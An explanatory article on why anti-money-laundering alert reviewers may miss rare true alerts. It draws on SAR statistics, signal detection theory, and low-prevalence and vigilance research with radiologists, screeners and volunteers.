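# Low alert prevalence and loss of vigilance among anti-money-laundering alert reviewers

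## What do alert reviewers do, and how rare are true alerts?

Money laundering is the practice of making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. Most countries require banks to watch for it. Banks do so mainly with software that scans customers' transactions and raises an alert when activity matches a rule or a statistical model's pattern. An alert means only that the activity needs review. An alert reviewer, who is a bank employee or contractor, then either closes the alert or escalates it for full investigation. If the bank is suspicious after the investigation, it files a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities. Some countries use other names, such as "suspicious transaction report".

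Most alerts concern harmless activity, and at many banks reviewers close more than nine in ten without escalating them. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. They found it mostly in image-search tasks, often with baggage screening or radiology in mind, and not in banks. Whether it also affects alert reviewers depends partly on what their work involves and partly on how rare true alerts are in their queues. A true alert is one that a correct review would escalate, and prevalence is the share of reviewed alerts that are true.

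### One alert, from rule to report

In an invented example, a restaurant owner deposits $9,400 in cash into a business account on a Monday, $8,900 that Thursday and $9,600 the next Monday. US banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in one business day, and some people split up their deposits to stay under that threshold. This is called structuring, and it is illegal in itself. To catch it, the bank's monitoring system raises an alert when an account receives three or more cash deposits between $8,000 and $10,000 within two weeks. The owner's third deposit triggers an alert.

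Bank staff chose those thresholds. Lower ones would catch more people who structure transactions, but would also flag far more law-abiding restaurants. In *Automated Transaction Monitoring* (2021), the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) asks banks to test their rules before and after deployment, review the whole monitoring programme at least once a year, and check that tools for reducing false positives do not suppress activity they should report.

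In the United States SARs go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) breaks the road to a SAR into six stages:

1. The bank maintains a monitoring system.
2. Someone reviews each alert and decides whether it points to a real risk or is a false positive.
3. Staff gather more information on the alerts that survive and turn them into cases.
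4. A more senior level reviews each case and decides whether the bank must report it.
5. Staff document any decision not to report.
6. Staff write and file the SAR.

FinCEN offers this as a conceptual framework. Banks don't have to organise themselves this way, and a case can go back a stage. Alert reviewers work on stage 2.

For the restaurant, the reviewer's screen might show the rule that fired, the three deposits, the customer's declared line of business and expected turnover, a year of earlier transactions, and any past alerts with their outcomes. If the owner declared cash takings of about $18,000 a week and last year's statements show the same Monday and Thursday deposits, the reviewer closes the alert. If the owner instead declared takings of $6,000 a week, a relative's account received similar sums on the same days at another branch, and both accounts sent the money abroad within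 a day, the reviewer escalates the alert.

The deposits that triggered the alert are identical in the two versions, which fits the law. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with four banking regulators that October, confirms that deposits at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require a bank to file. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer arranged them to avoid the reporting rule, and the sum involved must be at least $5,000. The deposits therefore do little to settle whether the bank must file, and the reviewer has to look for the evidence that matters in the surrounding records.

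If the reviewer escalates the alert, investigators build the case and may ask the owner where the cash came from. US regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks can ask customers such questions without breaching SAR confidentiality, as long as they do not reveal that a SAR exists, according to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a round-up by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The bank generally has 30 calendar days to file a SAR after it first detects facts that may call for one, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect.

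There are few good public figures for how long the first review of an alert takes. FinCEN gave no estimate in its 2020 notice because it lacked the data. For cases not dismissed at the first review, it estimated 20 minutes to decide whether a case merits a SAR, and another 25 minutes to document a decision not to file.

Industry figures give a rough upper limit on the average time for a first review. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 15 members with at least $100 billion in assets and estimated that they spend 21.41 staff hours for every SAR filed. FinCEN's estimate at the time was 1.98 hours. The larger figure includes all staff time on alerts, investigations, drafting and quality checks, including work on alerts that never lead to a SAR. An earlier survey by the same group, described below, implies about 25 alerts per SAR, which works out to about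 51 minutes per alert across all stages. The two surveys cover different years and different sets of banks, so this is only a guide, but the average first review at a large bank probably takes well under an hour.

Closing an alert may leave little written record. According to FinCEN's 2025 FAQs, no rule requires a bank to document a decision not to file a SAR, and a short statement is usually enough if the bank chooses to write one. Banks had previously felt pressure to write much more. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* quotes Treasury Undersecretary Hurley, who acknowledged the industry's complaint of an "increasingly onerous level of documentation" for such decisions.

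A bank's own policy can still require more, but the closing note on the restaurant could lawfully read, "Cash deposits consistent with declared turnover and prior year. No further action." Anyone who rechecks the closure later will learn the reviewer's conclusion but little about which records the reviewer opened.

FinCEN (2026) proposed in April to rewrite the rules for anti-money-laundering programmes as a whole. Three banking regulators made matching proposals, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Under the Federal Reserve's version, supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures. All of these were still proposals in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

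### The reviewer's errors and the system's errors

A review can end in four ways. The table below illustrates them with 1,000 alerts, of which 40 are true. That 4% is close to what the large US banks reported for 2017, but the other numbers are made up.

| | Reviewer escalates | Reviewer closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True alert** | 32 correct escalations | 8 misses | 40 |
| **Harmless alert** | 60 needless escalations | 900 correct closures | 960 |
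| **Total** | 92 | 908 | 1,000 |

All 960 harmless alerts are false positives, which are errors of the monitoring system. The reviewer's errors are the 8 misses and the 60 needless escalations. In banking, a "false-positive rate" of 96% means that 960 of the 1,000 alerts were harmless. It measures the monitoring system's performance, not the reviewer's. In psychology, a "false alarm" would be one of the 60 needless escalations, so the two literatures are easy to confuse. The monitoring system can also fail to raise an alert on real laundering. Reviewers never see those cases, and the table does not include them.

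Overall accuracy is a bad measure here. This reviewer got 932 of the 1,000 alerts right, but one who closed them all without reading them would get 960 right and miss every true alert.

Misses are also hard to find afterwards. The 8 misses are among 908 closed alerts, so a colleague who rechecked closed alerts at random would review about 114 for each miss found.

### Where "more than 90 percent" comes from

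The claim that more than nine in ten alerts are false positives is common but often unsupported. For example, McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) says in a footnote that this is true of "most banks" but gives no source.

The best-documented numbers come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 member banks by the Bank Policy Institute, the banks' lobby group. The banks had from about $50 billion to over $500 billion in assets. In 2017, they employed more than 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering compliance, reviewed approximately 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs. That is about one SAR for every 25 alerts. If a false positive is an alert that did not lead to a SAR, about 96% of the alerts were false positives.

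In the full survey report, as FinCEN cites it, an average of 42% of cases ended in a SAR, based on estimates by 13 banks. A case is an alert that somebody judged not to be a false positive. If 640,000 SARs were 42% of the cases, there were about 1.5 million cases, or 9.5% of the alerts. The first review would then have closed around 90% of alerts, and later stages would have dropped most of the remaining non-SARs. So "more than 90 percent" is about right for these banks whether it means alerts closed at first review or alerts that did not lead to a SAR. The two rates differ by some five or six points, though, and people who quote the figure seldom say which they mean.

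Both rates are approximate. FinCEN points out that the alert count covered only money laundering while the SAR count included fraud, which makes alerts look more productive than they were. But several alerts can feed a single case, and several cases can end up in a single SAR, which makes alerts look less productive. The survey is also nearly a decade old and comes from an organization that argues for lighter reporting rules. I still expect the order of magnitude to be right for large US banks at the time.

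Regulators have not had much better data. When FinCEN needed to estimate how many cases lay behind the 2.3 million original SARs of 2019, it applied the 42% from the banks' survey to every kind of filer, including casinos and money transmitters, because it lacked similar data on them.

Estimates that extend beyond the United States are similar but less precise. In *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, Redhead (2021) drew on published material and 63 interviews with people in compliance, regulation, law enforcement and related fields across North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. Redhead puts false positives at roughly 70–95% of alerts and the share of alerts that become reports at 2–10%, but warns that such data are difficult to collate. The two ranges do not add up to 100%, presumably because some alerts that look real at first review do not lead to a report.

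### Why "led to a SAR" is a poor stand-in for the right answer

These figures all treat a SAR as the sign of a true alert, because banks have little else to count. But a SAR exists only if the reviewer escalated the alert, so the reviewer's decision helps to create the label that would be used to judge that decision. If the reviewer wrongly closes the alert on the restaurant, the bank counts it as a false positive.

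A little algebra makes the problem plain. Let *p* be the true prevalence, *h* the share of true alerts that reviewers escalate, and *f* the share of those escalations that end in a SAR. Let *e* be the share of harmless alerts that reviewers escalate, and *g* the share of those that end in a SAR anyway. The SAR rate that the bank observes is then

*r* = *p* × *h* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × *e* × *g*

In the table above, *p* is 4%, *h* is 80% and *e* is 6.25%. If investigators never err (*f* = 1, *g* = 0), the bank sees a SAR rate of 3.2%. If the reviewers get worse and miss half of the true alerts, the rate drops to 2%, and true alerts appear rarer than before. If the reviewers stay the same but cautious investigators file on a third of the needless escalations, the rate rises to 5.2%, although the prevalence is 4% in all three cases.

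Banks may file reports just to be safe. Redhead describes how penalties for weak monitoring have pushed banks into "defensive postures", and a bank that files whenever it is in doubt will report some innocent customers.

A SAR records a suspicion. It is not a reflection of guilt or a legal judgment that a crime took place, according to a Bank Policy Institute press release. A reviewer can be right to escalate an alert on a customer who later turns out to be innocent, because whether a review was correct depends on what the records supported at the time.

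Counting police inquiries as a label for true alerts can miss SARs that were useful, because an agency can use a SAR without contacting the bank. In the 2018 survey, the banks that tracked inquiries from law enforcement reported that a median of 4% of SARs led to one, which would be fewer than two in every thousand alerts when applied to the totals. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2020 that law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs, by FinCEN's count, and that the FBI searches all of them electronically. In GAO's own survey of six federal agencies, an estimated 72% of staff who conducted investigations had used reports that banks and other firms file under the same law, which include both SARs and routine cash reports.

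These numbers are evidence that SARs are useful, but not that any given SAR was correct, because whether anyone looks at a report or follows up on it doesn't show whether it was right. Few cases get a definite answer, and Redhead found that authorities give banks only limited feedback on the reports they file. Alerts that reviewers close usually get no outside answer at all.

### Prevalence differs from queue to queue

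The 4% is an average over millions of alerts at 19 banks. Individual reviewers see different rates because their queues come from different rules and customers. EY (2018), a survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and elsewhere, found that the share of alerts that became SARs had not improved since 2014, and that the shares in retail and corporate banking were diverging.

True matches are far rarer in sanctions screening, where software compares names on payments and accounts with official lists. The Bank Policy Institute reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million. That rate seems to be based on everything the software screened, not just the possible matches that people reviewed, so it probably isn't the prevalence in a reviewer's queue.

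At least one bank has a queue in which most alerts are productive. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, for finding money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. Analysts confirmed 61% of alerts as mules under the old rules, which fed five separate reports, and 89% under a new machine-learning model. The number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, which implies that confirmed mules rose from roughly 129 to 269 a month.

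The high yield comes partly from the bank's choice of threshold. Each week the model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases, and the analysts have time for about 100. The bank passes on only those that score 0.8 or higher. In a test on cases that analysts had already reviewed, about 82% of the mules scored that high, and the rest fell below the threshold. A bank can therefore set the prevalence in its review queue, within limits, but a higher prevalence can mean that the system itself misses more offenders.

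The 89% needs careful reading because it covers one month of live use by three analysts at one bank. The old figure combines five reports that may have differed a good deal. The paper also gives the workload as 100 reviewed cases a week, which is hard to reconcile with 302 alerts a month. More importantly, although police seizure orders supplied some of the labels used to train the model, alerts counted as "confirmed" based on the decisions of analysts who had seen the model's findings and a language model's written explanation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that analysts can disagree on borderline cases and that undetected mules distort the data.

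Even with a generous allowance for error, OCBC's alert queue is very different from the one in the 2018 survey of large US banks. A reviewer who closed every alert without reading it would have been right about 96% of the time at the US banks, if only alerts that led to suspicious activity reports (SARs) count as true, and about 11% of the time at OCBC.

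## Why do people miss more targets when targets are rare?

By the late 1960s, psychologists knew that people watching or listening for signals miss a larger share of them when the signals are rare. The signals they studied were brief, though, so a lapse of attention was enough to miss one. Baggage X-rays and the records behind an alert can stay on the screen until the reviewer dismisses them. Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, and two colleagues tested whether rarity still matters when people can look for as long as they like.

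### The first experiments

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures of cluttered, overlapping objects, meant to be about as ambiguous as an X-ray of a suitcase. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

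In an experiment with a prevalence of 1%, a person has to judge 2,000 pictures to see 20 targets, which is one reason most of the research uses students and other volunteers. Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that a radiologist might read thousands of cases in a year but not in an afternoon.

A larger follow-up in 2007, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, included a search for guns and knives in simulated luggage X-rays. Misses again rose considerably when prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe described an experiment of this kind in which volunteers missed about 20% of the threats when 20 were hidden among 40 bags, and about 40% when the same 20 were hidden among 1,000.

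Haste does not seem to fully explain the misses. People answer "no" faster when targets are rare, but when participants in the 2007 study received "speeding tickets" for very fast answers, meant to slow them down, the miss rate stayed fairly high.

Other groups have since found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, moving objects, skin lesions and cancers in mammograms. The effect may be stronger for even rarer targets. Mitroff and Biggs analysed data from a phone game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, so part of that gap could be because some objects are harder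 to see than others.

### Tests on people who search for a living

Volunteers have little at stake, and trained people doing their real jobs might behave differently. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in the breast-screening service of a large hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, with invented names and record numbers, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists. Fifty showed a cancer, and the other fifty came from women with no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer in the queue from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising one. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists each read all 100 cases in a laboratory over about three hours, at a prevalence of 50%.

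The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six. The false positive rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, and no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that, if anything, motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which seems right. But people may also take more care when they know someone is scoring them. A cleaner design was hardly possible, because radiologists would have noticed at once if 10% of their screening patients had cancer, and a low-prevalence laboratory session would have needed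 thousands of normal cases.

Wolfe has since suggested that low prevalence could account for perhaps half of the cancers that screening misses. That is a large extrapolation from 100 cases at one hospital, but the hospital result is still the best evidence that the effect occurs in skilled people at work.

Studies of other occupations offer some support. Evans, Wolfe and others had earlier found a similar effect in cytologists who read cervical screening tests. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli, Rubinstein and Horowitz, 2013) reports one in airport screeners. These screeners had only just finished training, so the study can't show whether years on the job would have helped.

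### Discriminability and criterion

When targets are rare, people could miss more of them because they become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or because they require more evidence before reporting one. Researchers can distinguish these explanations with signal detection theory, a statistical framework for yes-or-no judgments.

Suppose a reviewer's suspicion about each alert can be scored on a single scale. True alerts score higher on average than harmless ones, but the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. Discriminability, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The curves coincide when *d*′ is 0, so the reviewer is guessing, and they barely overlap when *d*′ is 4.

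The criterion, *c*, is the score above which the reviewer escalates, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. When *c* is 0, the share of true alerts missed equals the share of harmless alerts escalated. With a higher *c*, the reviewer closes more alerts, and therefore misses more true ones and escalates fewer harmless ones.

Researchers calculate both numbers from two rates. Let *H* be the share of targets to which a person says "yes", and *F* the share of non-targets to which the person also says "yes". The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a standard bell curve. Then

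*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The invented reviewer from the earlier table, who escalated 80% of true alerts and 6.25% of harmless ones, has a *d*′ of about 2.4 and a *c* of about 0.35.

A small experiment shows how the two measures change as targets become rarer. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked ten volunteers to look for tools among toys, birds, clothes and fruit at three levels of prevalence. The last two columns below are approximate because they are calculated from the group's average error rates.

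| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled while *d*′ stayed the same. By this measure, the volunteers could tell tools from other objects as well as before, but they became much less willing to report one.

The distinction between sensitivity and criterion helps explain an apparent conflict in the radiology research. Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy in a laboratory. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which, like *d*′, reflects how well people separate the two kinds of case and does not depend on their criterion for calling a case positive. When the team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had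 shifted with prevalence in a way that fits a change of criterion.

The mammographers' results are less clear than the volunteers'. Their criterion rose from about −0.3 in the laboratory to 0.2 in the clinic, but *d*′ also fell, from about 1.8 to 1.4. The fall in *d*′ may mean little, because the data include only 50 cancers and a mixture of readers.

A constant *d*′ could also mask a modest loss of discriminability, because its formula assumes that scores for targets and non-targets are equally spread out. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, say that recent experiments on prevalence favour another measure, *d*a, with a slope of 0.6, which assumes that target scores vary more than non-target scores. By this measure, the volunteers' ability in the table falls from about 3.3 to 3.0 as tools become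 rare. The change of criterion still explains more of the increase in misses.

### More evidence demanded, and less time spent looking

A criterion explains how people judge an item they are looking at, but in a search they must also decide when to stop looking. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* that prevalence affects both decisions.

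In this account, a person searching a bag attends to one object at a time and decides whether there is enough evidence to call it a weapon. The criterion sets how much evidence is enough. After each "no", the person either moves on to another object or gives up and declares the bag safe, depending on a second setting, the quitting threshold. When weapons are rare, the criterion rises and the quitting threshold falls.

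In one of their experiments, targets appeared in 98% of searches. People did not say "yes" any faster, although they should have if prevalence only changed how hastily they gave the more frequent answer. False alarms did increase, as they would with a lower criterion. In further tests, the criterion and the time people took to say "no" changed with prevalence, while *d*′ and the time they took to say "yes" did not. A single overall criterion cannot easily explain these results.

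If this explanation also applies to banks, the two thresholds would affect the restaurant alert from the previous section in different ways. A reviewer with a high criterion would look at the relative's account, see the matching deposits, decide that they are probably innocent and close the alert. A reviewer with a low quitting threshold would close it without ever opening the relative's account, and could write an identical closing note.

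A later experiment supports the idea that people stop sooner, though the difference was small. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024), people searching still images took an average of 3.94 seconds to say "no" when targets were rare and 4.20 seconds when they were more common.

But early stopping cannot be the whole explanation. The 2024 study also used moving displays, which people monitored continuously and responded to only when they saw a target. They never had to answer "no", so they could not do so too soon, yet they still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. The study attributes this to how much evidence people need before they respond to an object.

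Researchers also describe the first threshold in more than one way. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) treats a judgment as a gradual build-up of evidence towards one of two boundaries, "target" or "distractor". Low prevalence moves the starting point closer to "distractor", so a person needs more evidence to reach "target" and less to reach "distractor". This produces much the same errors as a higher *c*.

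### Could it be a habit of pressing "no"?

Fleck and Mitroff had a simpler explanation, that the misses are errors of movement. Someone who has pressed the "no" key hundreds of times in a row may see the target but press "no" again before they can stop themselves.

To test this, they gave another ten volunteers the same pictures and an extra key that reversed the previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 27% of tools at the lowest prevalence, much like the group in the table. After corrections, they missed 10% at the lowest prevalence and 4% at 50% prevalence, a difference that was not statistically significant. The volunteers used the key almost entirely to correct misses, so they often knew straight away that they had missed a tool.

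This is good evidence that slips of the finger caused many of the misses in that experiment, but weaker evidence that they caused all of them. With ten people and 20 rare targets each, the test could easily have failed to detect a real difference between 4% and 10%. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) followed it up and found that people still frequently missed some types of rare targets even when they could correct their responses.

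The mammography experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that habitual key-pressing explains the misses. Fleck and Mitroff noted that their volunteers answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. They concluded that fast responding was unlikely to explain misses in radiology, and cited Gur's 2003 result as support. Six years later, Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more than twice as many cancers in the clinic as in the laboratory. These radiologists had to write a report on each case, so stray keystrokes are not a plausible explanation. Habitual key-pressing probably inflates the effect in fast computer tasks, but it can't explain the effect in slower work.

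### The 2026 meta-analysis

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete summary so far, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compares a low prevalence, between 1% and 30%, with a medium one of 40% to 60%. Most of the low conditions fall between 2% and 5%, a range that includes the 4% of alerts that led to SARs at the large US banks.

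Caruso and colleagues express each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. They subtract the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence one, so a negative number means that people were stricter when targets were rare. For the criterion, the average was *g* = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), a very large effect by the standards of psychology. Because the standard deviations describe how much results vary between people, this does not mean that *c* itself moved by 1.80.

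The average difference in *d*′ was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, which is not a reliable change. An earlier meta-analysis of 37 comparisons from 13 publications (Horowitz, 2017) reached the same two conclusions.

The size of the effect varied considerably across studies. Caruso and colleagues estimate that the true criterion effect in a new study would usually fall between −3.50 and −0.10, so the direction is quite predictable, but the size could range from negligible to very large. Part of the variation comes from how far prevalence fell. Each additional percentage point of difference between the two conditions was associated with a further shift in criterion of about 0.05.

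Professionals and novices did not differ reliably, which agrees with the studies of radiologists and screeners but does not prove that experience has no effect. The mammography experiment is not among the 29 publications, so it is separate evidence.

The average of −1.80 may overestimate the effect. Smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, which often happens when researchers or journals leave weak results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are the likelier cause, and they doubt that missing results could overturn the finding. The direction of the effect is hard to dispute because the average is so far from zero. But its size is less certain than the narrow interval suggests, because they could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons they found.

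### Feedback makes people stricter

The new result in the meta-analysis is that the criterion shift was larger in experiments where the computer told people after every picture whether they were right. The shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger than in experiments with no feedback, but this estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.08 to 1.86. Feedback summaries at the end of a block of trials made no detectable difference, but all six estimates for them came from a single publication.

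An earlier experiment suggests why feedback matters. Lyu, Levari and colleagues showed people dots on a scale from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue (*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, 2021). After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the scale dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. When people received feedback, they became stricter and called fewer ambiguous dots blue, but when the same people received none, they became more lenient and called more of them blue. Their *d*′ hardly changed in either case.

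Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that people adjust their answers based on what they can keep track of. Without feedback, a person notices only that "yes" answers have become unusual, and may compensate by saying "yes" more often. With feedback, the person also sees their mistakes. When targets are rare, most chances for error involve non-targets, so more of the visible mistakes are false alarms, and the person says "yes" less often to avoid them.

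The lenient response is called prevalence-induced concept change. Levari and colleagues described it in 2018 and found it in judgments of dots, threatening faces and unethical research proposals. Reviewing an alert is in some ways more like judging a research proposal than like finding a gun in a suitcase. In true search tasks, removing feedback seems to weaken the strict response without reversing it. This happened in experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, and the blood cell research tested both experts and novices.

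Alert reviewers seldom learn whether a closure was right, so the experiments without feedback may better reflect their work. If so, the low-prevalence effect would be smaller than the overall average and could be absent. But the effect can occur without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and their volunteers still missed three times as many tools when tools were rare. The volunteers had been told in advance how common the tools would be, however, which may have had the same effect as feedback. Radiologists get only partial feedback at best, and those in the mammography experiment showed a clear effect.

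### When is it right to lean towards "no"?

A higher criterion is often sensible. Evans and colleagues give the example of something that looks like a flying saucer, which is probably something else. If true alerts are rare, most alerts that look moderately suspicious are harmless, and a reviewer who ignored this would escalate far too many.

Signal detection theory says where the line should go. For an alert with a suspicion score of *x*, the bell curve for true alerts is *e*^(*d*′*x*) times as high as the one for harmless alerts. With a prevalence of *p*, escalating is worthwhile when

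*p* × *e*^(*d*′*x*) × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a needless escalation)

Solving for *x* gives the criterion with the lowest expected cost:

*c* = ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a needless escalation / cost of a miss)] / *d*′

Take a reviewer with a *d*′ of 2 and a queue in which 5% of alerts are true. If the two errors cost the same, the best criterion is ln(19)/2, or 1.47. The reviewer then catches 32% of true alerts and escalates 0.7% of harmless ones. At *c* = 0, the same reviewer would catch 84% of true alerts but escalate 16% of harmless ones. For 1,000 alerts, the figures are:

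| | Misses | Needless escalations | Total errors | Total cost if a miss costs 19 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1.47 | 34 | 6 | 40 | about 650 |
| *c* = 0 | 8 | 151 | 159 | about 300 |
| Close everything | 50 | 0 | 50 | 950 |

The last column gives each needless escalation a weight of 1. If a miss has the same weight, a reviewer with a *d*′ of 2 can do no better than to miss 34 of the 50 true alerts, which results in only ten fewer errors than closing every alert unread. If a miss has 19 times the weight, this exactly offsets the rarity of true alerts, and the best criterion is 0.

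The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate how a reviewer weighs misses against needless escalations. The invented reviewer from the earlier table, with a *d*′ of 2.4, a *c* of 0.35 and a prevalence of 4%, is behaving as if a miss were about ten times as bad as a needless escalation, though nobody need have chosen that ratio.

People shift their criterion in the direction given by the formula. If costs stay the same, a drop in prevalence from 50% to 2% should have raised the criterion of Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers by about 1.0, and it rose by about 0.8. The same calculation gives a rise of nearly 3 for a drop from 50% to 1%, but the mammographers' criterion rose by only about 0.4. Their costs did change, however, because a missed cancer could harm a patient in the clinic but not in the laboratory. They may have been right to raise their criterion by less than the calculation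 gives, and an even smaller rise might have been better.

Stopping a review early is harder to justify this way, because the formula applies only to evidence already gathered. A reviewer who skips the relative's account has less evidence, and no choice of criterion can make up for that. But time spent on one alert is taken from others, so some early stopping is also sensible.

Whether a reviewer who leans towards closing alerts is making a mistake therefore depends on how misses are weighed against false alarms. Wolfe argues that in cancer screening and airport security, fewer false alarms do not easily make up for the extra misses. A bank would have to decide how many needless escalations it is willing to investigate to avoid one miss. A reviewer with a criterion of 1.47 is doing the job well if the answer is one, but is costing the bank more than twice as much as necessary if the answer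 is 19.

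## Is this the same as attention fading over a shift?

A reviewer might also miss a true alert because it comes late in a long session. Psychologists call this decline in detection over the course of a monitoring task the vigilance decrement. It is easy to confuse with the low-prevalence effect, because both concern rare targets and make people say "no" more often. But the remedies differ, because a break may refresh a tired reviewer but doesn't make true alerts more common.

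### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed German submarines more often the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he built a laboratory version of the job called the Clock Test. As Shalev describes it in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second, and the observer had to report whenever it skipped a step. There were 12 skips every 20 minutes, so 1% of the pointer's movements were targets.

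Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detection fell after the first half hour and stayed low. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports an initial fall of about 10%, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. People who took the break recovered fully. In another version, people watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. When the message came after an hour, urging them to try harder, their detection rose sharply.

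Many later experiments have found a similar curve. According to the National Academies chapter, the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. Skips were equally rare throughout Mackworth's sessions, so a change in prevalence cannot explain the decline.

### Tired, bored or stricter?

According to resource theories, sustained attention draws on a limited mental supply that runs down faster than it recovers. This fits the finding that detection usually falls more steeply when events come faster. In underload theories, by contrast, people miss signals because monotonous work demands too little of them and their minds wander.

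People may also raise their criterion during a session, meaning they need stronger evidence before they report a signal. The National Academies chapter suggests this may happen because people begin by expecting more signals than they get, then adjust as they learn the true rate. If so, part of the vigilance decrement is the low-prevalence effect, observed while people are still learning how rare the targets are. Training experiments support the idea that expectations matter. People who had practised with frequent signals did better in later sessions than people who had practised with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in those sessions.

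To separate these explanations, researchers have asked whether discriminability (*d*′) falls over a session or only the criterion rises. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, describes two teams that reached opposite conclusions in 1963. Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion became stricter, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that *d*′ fell. Many researchers later accepted the compromise view that *d*′ falls only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or rapid events.

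Recent work has cast doubt even on that, partly because a lapse of attention can look like a loss of *d*′. Suppose an observer reports 80% of signals and 1% of non-signals, which gives a *d*′ of 3.2 and a criterion of 0.7. Later the observer is inattentive for a fifth of the time but judges as well as before for the rest. The rates drop to 64% and 0.8%, so *d*′ appears to fall to 2.8 and the criterion to rise to 1.0.

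Newer methods estimate lapses separately from sensitivity and criterion. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that one study of this kind found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses over time. Later studies with the same approach confirmed only the stricter criterion and the increase in lapses. This weakens the case that people gradually lose the ability to tell signals from non-signals, but it doesn't show why they become stricter or stop attending. Fatigue, boredom and a growing reluctance to make an effort could all cause these changes.

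Two experiments varied prevalence and time on task together. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. One disk was larger on 2% to 36% of trials, depending on the condition. People gave fewer correct reports and fewer false alarms when targets were rarer, and both also tended to fall during the session. The criterion rose slightly over time, more so when targets were rare, while *d*′ averaged over all conditions did not change. The effects of prevalence and time on task therefore seem to be distinct, but rarity may make the decline over time steeper.

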